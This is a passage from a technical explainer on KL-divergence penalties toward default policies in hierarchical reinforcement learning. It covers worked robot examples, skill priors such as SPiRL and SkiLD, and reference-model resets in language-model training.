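Tirumala and colleagues note that when z has only a few possible values, the agent can sum over all of them and use the action KL directly. Salter and colleagues used ten discrete latent actions and summed over them instead of sampling.

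Another option is to give latent actions to the default policy but not to the trained policy. A separate network then infers from a trajectory which latent actions the default would have used to produce it. This also gives an upper bound on the divergence, and the gap is the average divergence between the network's inference and the default's true posterior. The shared-latent method replaces that network with the policy's own high level. In effect, it assumes that the default would have chosen the same latent action as the policy to produce the same behaviour.

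### Three changes to a pair of skills

Suppose the robot at the fork has a "right" skill and a "left" skill. In the default policy, the "right" skill turns right nine times in ten, and the "left" skill turns right one time in ten. The default policy chooses each skill half the time, so overall it turns right half the time.

In case A, training doesn't change the skills, but the robot now chooses "right" nine times in ten. In case B, the robot still chooses each skill half the time, but both skills now turn right 99 per cent of the time. In case C, the skills swap behaviours, so the one called "right" turns right one time in ten and the one called "left" turns right nine times in ten.

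| Change to the policy | High-level KL | Low-level KL | Joint KL | Action KL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: same skills, chosen 0.9/0.1 | 0.368 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.222 | 0.146 |
| B: same choice, both skills turn right | 0 | 1.148 | 1.148 | 0.637 | 0.511 |
| C: the skills swap names | 0 | 1.758 | 1.758 | 0 | 1.758 |

In case A, the high-level KL is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.368. The robot now turns right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the action KL, the divergence of (0.82, 0.18) from (0.5, 0.5), is 0.222. The action KL is lower because the skills overlap. A right turn usually comes from the "right" skill but can also come from the "left" one, so the turn probabilities change less than the skill probabilities.

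The difference comes from the posteriors over skills. In case A, the two skills are equally likely to have produced a left turn, whereas under the default the "left" skill produces nine in ten left turns. The divergence between the two posteriors is 0.511 after a left turn and 0.066 after a right turn. Weighting these values by 0.18 and 0.82 and adding them gives the gap of 0.146.

Case B changes behaviour much more. The robot almost never goes left, although it still chooses the "left" skill for half of its deliveries. The "right" skill has barely changed, with a divergence of 0.071, but the divergence of the "left" skill is 2.225, and the average is 1.148. A penalty on the high level alone is zero here because it depends only on how often the robot chooses each skill, so training is free to change what the skill does.

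In case C, the robot's turns have the same probabilities as before, so the action KL is zero. But the joint KL is the largest in the table, because it compares skills that have the same name. Names don't affect the action KL, which is the same for any two agents that turn equally often in each direction, however they divide the work internally.

That can also be a disadvantage. If engineers read z to find out where the robot is going, z will mislead them in case C, because a robot that has chosen "left" now usually goes right. Of the two penalties, only the joint penalty discourages this.

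The joint KL therefore makes sense only if z has the same meaning in the policy and the default, which Tirumala and colleagues state as an assumption. If training starts from a new low-level policy, the penalty itself pushes the policy to use each z for the same skill as the default, but it may not succeed at once. Suppose a robot's skill names are swapped relative to the default's, and it has learned to choose "left" for right-hand parcels. Correcting the skills without also correcting the choices would send parcels to the wrong side, so the robot could lose reward on the way to a policy that delivers just as well and has no low-level penalty.

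### Separate weights for the two levels

The penalty doesn't need to use the same weight for both terms of the chain rule. A more general version subtracts

α_H KL(π^H‖π0^H) + α_L Σ_z π^H(z|x) KL(π^L‖π0^L)

from the reward. Salter and colleagues write their objective with separate weights of this kind. In their main experiments, however, the policy and the default shared the low-level policy, so the low-level term was zero and the results don't show how to balance the two.

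For a single decision, where the value Q of an action doesn't depend on z, the best response follows from the closed form for one level, applied twice. The best low-level policy is proportional to π0^L(a|z,x) exp(Q(x,a)/α_L), which makes the value of choosing z

V(x,z) = α_L log Σ_a π0^L(a|z,x) exp(Q(x,a)/α_L).

The best high-level policy is proportional to π0^H(z|x) exp(V(x,z)/α_H). Suppose again that turning right earns a reward of 1 and turning left earns nothing. With the default skills from the example above, the optimal robots are:

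| High-level weight | Low-level weight | Chance of choosing "right" | Chance of turning right | Action KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | Skills frozen | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.62 |

If the low-level weight is zero, the robot leaves its choice of skill unchanged and makes both skills turn right every time. The result resembles case B, and the remaining high-level penalty has no effect on behaviour. If the high-level weight is zero instead, the robot always chooses the "right" skill and improves it slightly. The low-level penalty still keeps that skill from changing much, but it doesn't preserve the habit of going left half the time.

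Freezing the skills has the same effect as putting an infinite weight on the low-level penalty. The robot can then turn right at most nine times in ten, because no skill turns right more often than that.

The first row gives the same turning probability and divergence as a penalty on actions alone, as a comparison with the first corridor example shows. The results match because, with equal weights, the optimal joint distribution is proportional to π0(z,a|x) exp(Q(x,a)/α). The exponential doesn't contain z, so it leaves the posterior over z unchanged and the gap is zero. For one decision of this kind, penalizing actions alone therefore leads to the same final actions as penalizing both levels together, provided that training can adjust both levels freely and reaches the optimum. The measures differ when one level is frozen, when the weights differ, or while the policy is still learning.

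The weighted penalty is at least min(α_H, α_L) times the joint KL, and so at least the same multiple of the action KL. If either weight is zero, this lower bound is zero and no longer limits the action KL. The action KL is 0.637 in case B, which has no high-level penalty, and 0.222 in case A, which has no low-level penalty.

### Changes of description

In case C, only the policy's skills swapped names. If the default's skills had swapped names too, the joint KL would have stayed at zero. In general, applying the same one-to-one relabelling of z or a to both the policy and the default leaves all these divergences unchanged, because it reorders the terms in the sum without changing their values.

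The same is true of smooth one-to-one changes to continuous actions. If an engineer rewrites the robot's joint commands in degrees instead of radians, the probability densities of the policy and the default both shrink by a factor of about 57 per joint, and the factor cancels in their ratio. The entropy of a command, however, rises by about 4.05 nats per joint. This shift is constant, so it doesn't change which policy is best under an entropy bonus. With a nonlinear change of scale, the shift can vary between actions, which may change the best policy.

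Merging actions can lower the divergence. Suppose the robot can go left, go right along the wall, or go right down the middle, and the default policy takes these options with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. A policy that keeps the same split between left and right, but always stays by the wall when it goes right, has a divergence of 0.5 log 2 ≈ 0.35 nats. If we record only "left" and "right", the divergence is zero.

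By the chain rule, the divergence over detailed actions equals the divergence over merged actions plus the average divergence within each merged group. Merging drops the second term, which is zero only if the policy and the default divide each group in the same proportions. A penalty on coarse descriptions of behaviour, such as which corridor the robot took, therefore doesn't constrain the details those descriptions omit.

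A uniform default usually changes when the description changes. A default that is uniform over the three detailed options goes right two-thirds of the time, while one that is uniform over "left" and "right" does so half the time. Switching from one default to the other can raise or lower the penalty.

### Defaults with several modes

Latent actions make a difference even if the penalty applies only to primitive actions. An example from Tirumala and colleagues shows the size of this difference. In it, an agent steers to −1 or +1 depending on a light hidden from the default policy.

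Suppose that both cases are equally common and that the agent's steering varies around each value with a small standard deviation σ. The best single bell curve for the default, centred on 0, then has a variance of 1 + σ². The divergence of the policy from it is

½ log(1 + 1/σ²),

which is 2.31 nats for σ = 0.1. The default gives steering straight ahead about 1.6 times the probability density of either correct action. If the agent steers ten times more precisely, the divergence rises to 4.61 nats, so the penalty discourages precision as well as turning.

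If the default first draws "left" or "right" as a latent action, the agent can choose the correct value of z every time and keep the default's low level unchanged, so the joint KL is log 2, or 0.69 nats. The action KL is almost the same because the peaks hardly overlap. The action KL equals the information that the action carries about the light, and no default without access to the light could achieve a lower average. With the single bell curve at σ = 0.1, the other 1.61 nats arise because the default cannot represent the average of the two behaviours.

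Continuous latent actions work similarly. The default can draw z from one bell curve, but the low-level network can map different regions of z to bell curves centered on quite different actions. The sum of these curves can have several separate peaks.

The divergences measured on the box-pushing task, 2.64 with latent actions and 11.35 with a single Gaussian, are consistent with this argument. The comparison probably understates the advantage of latent actions. In the objective that Tirumala and colleagues used for models with a shared low level, the divergence is the high-level KL, which is at least as large as the action KL. For the flat default, the divergence is the action KL itself.

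The figures still call for some caution. The 2020 paper reports them for a task with one box and one target, averaged over 100 episodes and five training runs, but the 2019 paper reports identical numbers for one box and three targets. Neither paper states whether the numbers are totals per episode or averages per step.

A smaller experiment in the 2020 paper isolates the effect of the default's shape from the complications of robot control. An action is a point on a plane, and each of four tasks rewards points near its own target, except that one task has two equally good targets. The policy for each task is a single bell curve, and all four share a default. When the default was a mixture of bell curves, it matched the combined solutions almost perfectly. When it was a single round bell curve, it covered a broad area, and the policies became noisier because the added noise brought them closer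 to the default. On the task with two targets, the policies favoured the target nearer to where the default put its probability.

The ranking reversed on a new task that had its target elsewhere on the plane and allowed each policy only ten training iterations. The round bell curve was the better default because it gave some probability to the new target, while the mixture had concentrated on the old targets. A default that represents several modes accurately is useful when the new solution is among them, but it can hinder the agent when it isn't.

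Tirumala and colleagues also tried the version in which only the default has latent actions, on a simulated humanoid that had to walk in a given direction and change direction halfway through each episode. Defaults with latent actions, with a memory, and with neither all sped up learning modestly, though the one with latent actions did slightly worse than the others. All three helped considerably when transferred to a task of walking to a target. These exploratory results suggest that it matters less for the default to have several modes in walking than in tasks where it has to cover distinct alternatives.

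### A test of the level in a corridor maze

One experiment by Salter and colleagues compares penalties at different levels in the five-corridor maze. Each action is a number between 0 and 1, and each corridor has its own narrow interval that moves the agent further in. Numbers between these intervals leave the agent where it is. At the junction, a useful default policy has to spread its probability over several of the intervals.

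All the default policies in the comparison received one step of history. The trained policy always had two levels, even when the default had one. The scores are average returns over seven runs on the new tasks:

| Default and penalty | Two corridors | Four corridors |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical default, penalty on latent actions | 0.80 | 6.33 |
| Hierarchical default, penalty on primitive actions | 0.75 | 5.65 |
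| Flat default, penalty on primitive actions | 0.06 | 4.42 |
| Expert | 1 | 8 |

The last two kinds of agent differ only in whether the default has latent actions, so comparing these two is cleaner. The flat default hurt performance less on the four-corridor task, where rewards along the way partly made up for it. The researchers conclude that hierarchy might be unnecessary if the default represented several modes in another way.

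Salter and colleagues describe the benefit of penalizing latent actions instead of primitive ones as minimal. That fits the two-corridor task, where the difference of 0.05 is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.07 across runs that penalize primitive actions. But on four corridors the difference is 0.68, with a standard deviation of 0.13 for each method, so it is unlikely to be chance.

However, the level of the penalty may not explain that difference, because the agents also used different low-level policies. The agent with a penalty on latent actions kept its frozen low-level policy, so it started the new task already able to walk along corridors. The agent with a penalty on primitive actions had to train a new low-level policy from scratch, guided by the reward and the default. A test of the level alone would have to give both agents the same low-level policy and the same freedom to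 change it.

All seven runs also started from the same pretrained model, the best of four, so the spread between them doesn't include variation from earlier training. The comparison covers the corridor maze but not block stacking.

The maze may also make the level at which the penalty is applied matter less. Each corridor has its own interval of actions, so an action is strong evidence of which skill produced it. The posteriors over z are then nearly certain under both the policy and the default, and the gap between the joint KL and the action KL is small. A larger difference would be more likely in an environment where several skills use the same movements.

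The scores measure how well agents learned a new task within 150,000 steps, but they provide little evidence about which old behaviours survived. The frozen skills rule out case B, so the experiment can't show whether a penalty on latent actions would have been enough to keep the skills intact if training could have changed them.

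## Default policies that are frozen, shared or learned

Salter and colleagues froze the skills in their maze, so training could not change them regardless of the penalty. Other researchers let the skills or the default policy change while the agent learns. The objective can look the same in all these cases, but the divergence measures only how far the policy is from the current default. If the default moves, the divergence can stay small even when the agent's behaviour changes a lot.

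| Arrangement | What training can still change | What stays in place |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen default | The policy, subject to the penalty | The default, and a limit on the policy's distance from it |
| Default that learns alongside the policy | The policy and the default | Only what the default's inputs and design impose |
| One low-level policy for both, frozen | The high-level policy | The skills |
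| One low-level policy for both, still learning | The high-level policy and the skills | The high-level default, if it is frozen |
| Default replaced at intervals by the current policy | The policy and the default, in stages | The exclusion of actions with zero probability |

An agent with two levels can mix these arrangements, for example by combining a frozen high-level default with skills that still learn.

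### Frozen defaults

A frozen default limits how far away the best policy can end up. Let R be the return before the penalty. The optimal policy p must score at least as well as the default itself, which incurs no penalty, so

E_p[R] − α KL(p‖π0) ≥ E_π0[R],

and therefore

KL(p‖π0) ≤ (E_p[R] − E_π0[R]) / α.

KL here is the total over an episode, discounted if the rewards are. In the corridor example, the reward lies between 0 and 1 and α is 0.5, so the KL between the robot's optimal policy and its default is at most 2 nats. The same limit applies to any policy whose penalized return is at least as high as the default's. If the penalty covers both levels with equal weight, the limit applies to the joint KL and therefore to the action KL.

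Developers of language models commonly use this arrangement. According to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the reference model is typically a snapshot of the policy taken after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, and before any reinforcement learning. The snapshot is never updated, so it only has to compute the probability of each token the policy generates. Doing this for every sampled answer can still take a lot of compute at scale.

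A frozen default also keeps any flaws it had when its training stopped. Salter and colleagues fitted their defaults to the imitating policy but did not let the defaults influence that policy, so no default could pull it towards something easier to represent.

### One low-level policy for both

If the policy and the default use the same low-level network, π^L equals π0^L for every action, and the low-level log-ratio is log 1 = 0. The objective becomes

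E_π [ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) − α Σ_t γ^t KL(π^H(z|x_t)‖π0^H(z|x_t)) ].

Tirumala and colleagues (2020) describe sharing the low-level network as a hard constraint that forces the low-level divergence to zero. The constraint makes the two sets of skills identical, but what the skills do depends on whether the shared network can still learn.

Freezing the network has the same effect as an infinite low-level penalty weight, as the two-skill example showed. Letting it learn has the same effect on the policy as a low-level weight of zero. In that example, a zero weight left the choice of skill unchanged and made both skills turn right every time. The high-level and low-level KLs are then both zero.

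Even the action KL is zero here, because the default's skills have also changed and it now turns right every time. If the engineers had kept a copy of the original default, which turned right half the time, they would measure a divergence of 0.69 nats from it. Without that copy, they also have no record of the old skills. A separate low-level default would have preserved that record, even with a weight of zero.

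Shared skills that are still being learned are subject to some restrictions. In Tirumala and colleagues' experiments, the low-level policy didn't receive the task information, so it had to learn movements that would serve many goals. The high-level default was usually a fixed normal distribution over the latent action z, with mean 0 and variance 1. An alternative centred the distribution near the previous latent action to favour skills that persist over time, but agents learned more slowly with it. These restrictions encourage general skills without tying them to any earlier version, which is reasonable in the first round of training because there are no old skills to preserve.

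### New tasks with old skills

To transfer agents to new tasks, Tirumala and colleagues froze the shared low level and trained only a new high-level policy. Agents that had learned to push one box to one target then had to do so with three possible targets. Agents that had learned to move two boxes to two targets had to gather the boxes instead. The hierarchical defaults sped up learning considerably on both new tasks.

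On the gathering task, a flat default slowed learning. The researchers traced this partly to the earlier stage, where some runs had produced poor defaults. The results improved once they discarded those runs.

The comparison is better evidence about reusing skills than about where to apply the penalty. An agent with the shared low level can push a box from the first step, whereas an agent with a flat default has to relearn the movements, guided by the penalty, and has more parameters to train. Tirumala and colleagues attribute the advantage to the direct reuse of skills.

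Their gap-jumping task shows a drawback of this reuse. A four-legged ant runs along a straight corridor with a gap that varies in width but not position, and is rewarded for forward speed. With the walking skills it learned on an earlier task, it can cross narrow gaps but not wide ones. If those skills are frozen, a new high-level policy can only choose among ways of walking and may never combine them into a long jump.

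The researchers therefore gave the policy its own low level and kept the old one as the default, with a penalty at both levels. This agent learned to jump gaps of every width and ended up performing better than the agent with the shared low level. Initializing the new low level with the old one's weights made little difference. On this task, the old skills were useful as a default but too limited for the agent to be restricted to them.

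Salter and colleagues' method assumes the opposite, that the old skills suffice for the new task. They call this the modularity assumption and argue that it becomes more plausible as the earlier tasks become more varied. They propose two options for when it fails, but tested neither. One is to train the low level further, at the risk that it forgets its old skills, and the other is to add new skills by allowing more values of z.

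Adding skills would leave the old ones intact, but the high-level default would need to change. A default that had learned to choose among ten skills gives an eleventh zero probability, so the penalty for using it would be infinite. Someone would have to assign the new skill a probability. At one in a hundred, choosing it adds about 4.6 nats to the penalty each time.

### Defaults that learn alongside the policy

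A default policy learned during training follows the agent's policy as closely as its inputs allow. Galashov and colleagues note that the KL penalty then favours no particular behaviour in advance. It therefore encourages consistent behaviour, but doesn't tie the agent to how it behaved before training or to any source that people trust.

Suppose the robot's original default policy slows down near people 99 times in 100, and a new reward for fast deliveries encourages the robot to stop doing so. If the default is frozen, a robot that never slows down incurs a penalty of 4.6 nats at every encounter throughout training. If the default instead learns from the robot's behavior and receives the camera image, it soon assigns a high probability to keeping speed. Once that probability reaches 99%, the divergence is only 0.01 nats per encounter, while slowing down would incur 4.6 nats, so the penalty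 now discourages the original behavior.

Withholding information doesn't prevent this kind of drift. Hiding the parcel's label from the default still penalizes behaviour that varies with the label, but the robot ignores people on every delivery, so the default can learn that habit without the label. If the people were hidden instead, the default would have to average over corridors with and without them, which would penalize any special reaction to people, including slowing down.

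Most work on learned defaults aims to speed up learning rather than preserve behaviour, and drift can help with this. In *Towards an Understanding of Default Policies in Multitask Policy Optimization*, Moskovitz, Arbel and colleagues (2021) ask how good a default has to be before it speeds up learning. Their penalty is KL(π0‖π), which reverses the order of the policies in the penalty described so far. It weights the log-ratio by the default's probabilities, so it mainly discourages the agent from dropping actions that the default takes. The analysis assumes exact gradients and a separate parameter for every action in every state.

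Let N be the number of actions, and let d be the total variation distance between the default and the optimal policy in some state, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. For moderate penalty weights, the bound on the final error is proportional to the average over states of

κ(d) = 2N(1 − d) / [2N(1 − d) − 1].

For a uniform default, the bound has 2 in place of κ. κ is below 2 when d is below 1 − 1/N, which is the distance between a uniform policy and one that always takes the best action. A default therefore improves the bound if it is closer to the optimal policy than a uniform default is. With two corridors, the default has to choose the correct one more than half the time.

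Even a perfect default brings a limited gain. With many actions, κ approaches 1 as d goes to zero, which halves the error bound. The bound on the number of training updates grows with κ², so it falls to a quarter of its value. Moskovitz and colleagues call the gains over a uniform default relatively small.

For a family of tasks, the researchers apply the condition to the average distance between the default and the optimal policies. This average is lowest when the default always takes the action that is best in the most tasks. If nine parcels in ten go right, this default always turns right, and its average distance is 0.1. For a parcel that goes left, the distance is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. To avoid committing too early, they soften the default while the agent has seen only a few tasks.

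They tested the idea on small tasks in which an agent walks down a tree, turning left or right at each branch. The rewards are always in the same subtree but at different leaves, so the first few correct turns are the same in every task. They ran each agent on five tasks in succession and repeated this 20 times. Their method, which updates the default only after each task, solved the tasks most consistently. Defaults that learned throughout by minimizing a KL divergence had a weaker preference for the shared first turn, because early in each task they were copying a policy that hadn't learned it yet.

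Delaying the default's updates within each task improved the average reward, although the reward dropped slightly when the delay left the default too little time to learn. The default still regularized the policy during the delay. This was a toy experiment, but the problem it exposes would affect any default that starts copying a policy at the first step.

In the theory, distance from the optimal policy counts as a defect in the default policy. This makes sense if the reward captures everything the designers want. But if they chose the default because it slows down near people, and the reward doesn't include this, they may have wanted the default precisely because it differs from the optimal policy.

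### Trust regions

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms penalize or limit the policy's divergence from a recent copy of itself. They estimate the value of actions from data that this copy gathered, and the estimates become unreliable if the policy changes too much at once. Tirumala and colleagues point out that these limits, called trust regions, restrict the change at each iteration but not necessarily the final solution.

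KL(π‖π0) is at its minimum when the two policies are equal, so its gradient is zero there. If the default is always the current policy, training can converge only where the gradient of the reward is also zero, as it would without the penalty. Galashov and colleagues call a method a trust region only if its penalty leaves these convergence points unchanged. Their own objective doesn't meet this condition, and they note that it still wouldn't if they used an old copy of the policy as the default.

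They place their method and Distral between the two extremes. In both, the default changes during training, unlike a frozen one, but its restricted inputs or design keep it from fully matching the policy, so part of the penalty remains at the end.

### Replacing the default in stages

An intermediate arrangement keeps the default fixed for a while, then replaces it with the current policy and starts again. Developers of language models call this a reference reset. If each stage runs until it reaches its optimum, we can calculate the effect exactly.

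Let π_1 be the optimal policy for the original default π0. By the closed form for the optimal policy,

α log [π_1(a|x) / π0(a|x)] = Q_1(x,a) − V_1(x).

Since Q_1 is the reward plus the discounted expected value of the next history, the values of successive histories cancel when we add up these differences along a trajectory. For any policy π, the discounted sum is on average E_π[R] − V_1(x_0). With π_1 as the new default, the objective is therefore

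E_π[R] − α KL(π‖π_1) = 2E_π[R] − α KL(π‖π0) − V_1(x_0).

The last term doesn't depend on π. Dividing the rest by two shows that the second stage has the same optimum as regularizing toward the original default with half the penalty weight. After k stages with the same reward, the equivalent weight is α/k.

The table applies this to the robot whose original default turns right once in a hundred times, with a reward of 1 for turning right and α = 0.5:

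| Stage | Chance of turning right | Divergence from the current default | Divergence from the original default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 3.20 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.12 | 4.32 |
| 5 | 0.996 | 0.02 | 4.56 |

No stage moves the policy more than 0.42 nats from its default, and the five divergences add up to less than 1 nat. Yet the robot's policy ends 4.56 nats from where it started, well beyond the 2 nats a frozen default would have allowed. Someone who watched only the fifth stage's penalty would see 0.02 nats and might conclude that little had changed.

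Resets do preserve some features of the original default. An action with zero probability stays at zero, and two actions with exactly the same value keep their original ratio. For a single choice with rewards R(a) and R(b), the ratio after k stages is

π_k(a) / π_k(b) = [π0(a) / π0(b)] exp(k[R(a) − R(b)] / α).

But small differences in reward build up when the default is reset repeatedly. If walking down the middle of the corridor earns 0.01 more than walking along the wall, a frozen default with α = 0.5 lets the ratio of their probabilities shift by a factor of 1.02. After a hundred resets, the factor is 7.4. Errors in the reward accumulate in the same way. In practice, random fluctuations during training also carry over into each new default, so the policy may come to favor one of two behaviors that earn the same reward.

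### Reference resets in language models

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that during long training runs for reasoning, the KL term came to dominate the loss and the policy updates became smaller. The researchers therefore introduced resets, periodically replacing the reference model with a recent snapshot of the policy and restarting the optimizer. They kept the KL penalty because it stabilized training and helped the model keep producing varied answers.

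With a frozen default, we should expect updates to shrink as the policy approaches the point where more reward would no longer make up for the added divergence. Resetting the default removes this limit, which helps if the limit was preventing better reasoning, but it also removes the old default's constraint on all other behaviour.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that resetting the default policy gave better results than training with a lower KL penalty weight from the start. The reward in this training comes from a reward model, a network that predicts people's judgements and can be wrong about unfamiliar answers.

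The researchers also compared resets with a schedule that kept the original reference and divided the weight by i in stage i. By the calculation above, both methods have the same optimum at each stage. The schedule clearly improved on a constant weight but didn't match the resets. The researchers think each reset keeps the policy near the answers it found in the previous stage, where the reward model was still reliable, and that a falling weight doesn't do this. If they are right, resets help by changing the policies that training passes through, since the optimum is in theory the same.

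The researchers also varied the number of steps between resets in a summarization task with Pythia 1B, a small language model, keeping the total at 1,500 training steps. Longer stages, and so fewer resets, gave a better trade-off between divergence and the "gold" reward used to measure true quality.

Other methods move the reference model more often. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses resetting the reference to the current policy at every outer iteration and relates this to mirror descent, an optimization method that balances improvement at each step against distance from the current point. It also cites Zhang and Ba's method, which uses a moving average of the policy's parameters as the reference. This reference lags behind the policy and changes gradually, but over a long run it can move just as far.

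### A penalty towards the policy that gathered the data

In *Screenshots or Tools?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), the choice of reference policy decided whether a behaviour changed. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to operate a computer, either by clicking and typing from screenshots or by calling software tools with text commands. Before this training, the model rarely called the tools. The researchers added a bonus for each new call that ran without error, provided the tool could do more than read information. A call earned the bonus even if it changed nothing or the task failed.

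The bonus had no effect when training penalized divergence from the base model. Fan and colleagues explain that, at each step, the bonus changed the model less than the penalty pulled it back. They then penalized divergence from the rollout-time policy, which had gathered the current batch of data. Within 23 training steps, the rate of tool use on spreadsheet tasks rose from 0.03 to 0.33. The rate also rose, from 0.02 to 0.29, when the model always chose its most probable output, so the increase didn't come from random sampling.

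The model's accuracy on seven held-out spreadsheet tasks stayed at its original level, and none of the 48 held-out tasks went from lasting failure to lasting success. Nearly all the tool calls ran, but calls to the more complicated tools often achieved nothing. The model tried a find-and-replace with search patterns 23 times and never got the intended result.

Fan and colleagues trained each configuration once and give no rate of tool use for the run with the base-model penalty, so we don't know how much the choice of reference matters. They report that the ratio between the probabilities under the updated policy and under the rollout-time policy stayed at 1.0 during training. If so, the divergence between the two policies was close to zero, and the penalty can have had little effect. The successful run may be closer to training with no KL penalty than to training with a weaker one.

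## Default policies over skills, options and sub-goals

A KL penalty on the high level pulls the agent's choice of latent action z toward a default policy. Its effect depends on how long the agent keeps one z before choosing another, and on what z represents, which can be a short stretch of recorded movement, an option with its own stopping rule, or a place to reach.

### How long a choice lasts

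Suppose the delivery robot takes ten steps and can go left or right at each one. One default policy picks a new direction at every step, with equal probabilities. Another picks a direction once, also with equal probabilities, and keeps it for all ten steps. Both defaults have a marginal probability of 1/2 of going left at each step. But a policy that always goes left has a KL divergence of 10 log 2 ≈ 6.93 nats from the first default and only log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats from the second.

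A default can also lie between these extremes, for example by keeping its direction with a probability of 95% at each step and reversing it otherwise. The table gives the divergence in nats:

| Robot's behaviour | Default picks afresh each step | Default keeps its direction 95% of the time | Default picks once and holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 6.93 | 1.15 | 0.69 |
| Five steps left, then five right | 6.93 | 4.10 | Infinite |
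| Alternates at every step | 6.93 | 27.65 | Infinite |

The default that picks a direction afresh at each step gives every sequence of ten directions the same probability, so the penalty doesn't favour persistence. The longer a default's choices last, the smaller the penalty for persisting and the larger the penalty for changing course.

Duration also affects what the agent can learn. Suppose the robot earns a reward of 2 only if it goes left ten times in a row, and α is 0.5. The optimal robot does this 5% of the time with the default that picks afresh at each step, and 98% of the time with the default that holds its direction. A robot that begins by copying its default would earn the reward on average once in 1,024 attempts with the first default and once in two attempts with the second.

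A default with memory can reduce the KL by the same amount by inferring the direction from past actions, as at the three identical forks. A long-lasting z makes this inference unnecessary because it keeps the choice of direction fixed.

### SPiRL: skills from recorded movements

*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skill Priors* (Pertsch, Lee and Lim, 2020) introduced SPiRL (Skill-Prior RL), in which z stands for a fixed number H of consecutive actions. SPiRL learns these skills, and a default policy over them, from recordings of agents doing other tasks. The recordings don't need to include rewards, task labels or a solution to the new task.

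Training starts by cutting the recordings into pieces of H actions. An encoder network reads each piece and outputs a bell curve over z, which is a vector of ten numbers. A decoder network takes a z drawn from this curve and tries to reproduce the actions. Together, the two networks minimize

Σ_i (a_i − â_i)² + β KL(q(z|a_1, …, a_H)‖N(0, I)),

where q is the encoder's distribution, â_i is the reproduced action, N(0, I) is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension, and β is a small weight unrelated to the penalty weight α. The squared error forces z to contain enough information to rebuild the movement. The KL term keeps the codes for different movements close together, so that a randomly drawn z usually decodes into something like the recorded movements.

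The default policy over skills, which the researchers call the skill prior, is another network. It receives the state s at the start of a piece and outputs its own bell curve over z. Training minimizes the average of

KL(q(z|a_1, …, a_H)‖π0^H(z|s))

over the recordings. With the two distributions in this order, the default has to cover all the skills that the recordings contain for similar states. If a robot arm is already holding a kettle by its handle, for example, the default should favour lifting over sweeping. The default's training has no influence on the encoder.

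On a new task, the decoder stays as it is. The agent trains only a high-level policy, which picks a new z every H steps and maximizes

E [ Σ_k r̃_k − α KL(π^H(z|s_k)‖π0^H(z|s_k)) ],

where k counts the skills and r̃_k is the total reward while skill k runs. The underlying algorithm, soft actor-critic, normally adds an entropy bonus, which SPiRL replaces with this penalty. The policy and the default use the same decoder, so the penalty falls only on the choice of skill, once every H steps.

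During training, the algorithm raises the penalty weight α when the divergence per skill is above a target and lowers it when the divergence is below. The target was 1 nat for a maze and 5 nats for robot arms. Always choosing one particular skill out of 148 equally likely ones would give a divergence of about 5 nats, so the policy for the arms could differ considerably from the default. Since the target applies to each choice of skill, an episode with more choices allows a larger total divergence.

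Pertsch and colleagues tested the method in three simulated settings:

| Setting | Recordings | New task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 85,000 routes through small random mazes | Reach a goal in a maze four times larger | SPiRL reached the goal, and no baseline did |
| Block stacking | 37,000 sequences with five blocks | Stack as many of eleven blocks as possible | 3.5 blocks, against 1.5 for the best baseline |
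| Kitchen | 400 sequences of people steering a robot arm | Carry out four manipulations in an unfamiliar sequence | Four completed, against two with a single-action default and one with no learned default |

The kitchen results come from example runs, and the learning curves cover only three training runs per method. The baselines help explain the differences. An agent with a default over single actions explored the maze much less widely, as we would expect from the ten-step example. Another agent had SPiRL's skills but no learned default over them. In the maze, randomly drawn skills often drove it into walls, and on the robot tasks it did no better than an agent that learned from scratch.

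The penalty helped even when the high-level policy started as a copy of the default. When the researchers trained that policy with the ordinary entropy bonus instead, it quickly drifted away from the default and learned much more slowly. On block stacking, very short skills gave too little persistence, while very long ones slowed learning because a longer skill can contain many more different movements.

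The method performed worse with poor recordings. The agent stacked 2.0 blocks when half of the block-stacking data consisted of random actions, and 1.0 when three quarters did. The best baseline, which had clean recordings, stacked 1.5. Mediocre data did less harm in the maze. The researchers made new recordings with an imitation policy that hit the walls 2.5 times per run on average, and the agent still learned to reach a distant goal reliably within a million steps. An agent without the learned default had not reached it after three million.

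SPiRL's default policy receives only the current state. Salter and colleagues point out that it therefore can't learn a habit such as never going down the same corridor twice. The decoder produces all H actions from z alone, so if a person steps in front of the robot halfway through a skill, the robot will carry out the remaining actions before the high-level policy can choose again.

### SkiLD: a default for familiar territory

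*Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skills* (Pertsch, Lee and colleagues, 2021) introduces SkiLD, which adds a small set of demonstrations of the new task to the general recordings. Each skill is a ten-step sequence of actions under one z, but the low-level policy now receives the state at every step and can adjust its movements, which improved learning in the paper's tests. In SPiRL's tests, a decoder that received the state had made learning less stable, but it received only the state at the start of the skill. SkiLD freezes its low-level policy on the new task, so the penalty again falls on the choice of skill.

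There are two defaults over skills. One, π0^H, comes from the general recordings, as in SPiRL. The other, q_demo, comes from the demonstrations and is reliable only in states like those that the demonstrations visit. A classifier D(s), trained to distinguish demonstration states from other states, estimates the probability that a state belongs to the demonstrations. The penalty at each choice of skill is

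α_q D(s) KL(π^H‖q_demo) + α (1 − D(s)) KL(π^H‖π0^H).

The agent also gets a bonus for reaching states that the classifier considers likely to come from a demonstration. When the two penalty weights are equal, the penalty has the same optimum in a given state as a single penalty towards the distribution

m(z|s) ∝ q_demo(z|s)^D(s) π0^H(z|s)^(1 − D(s)).

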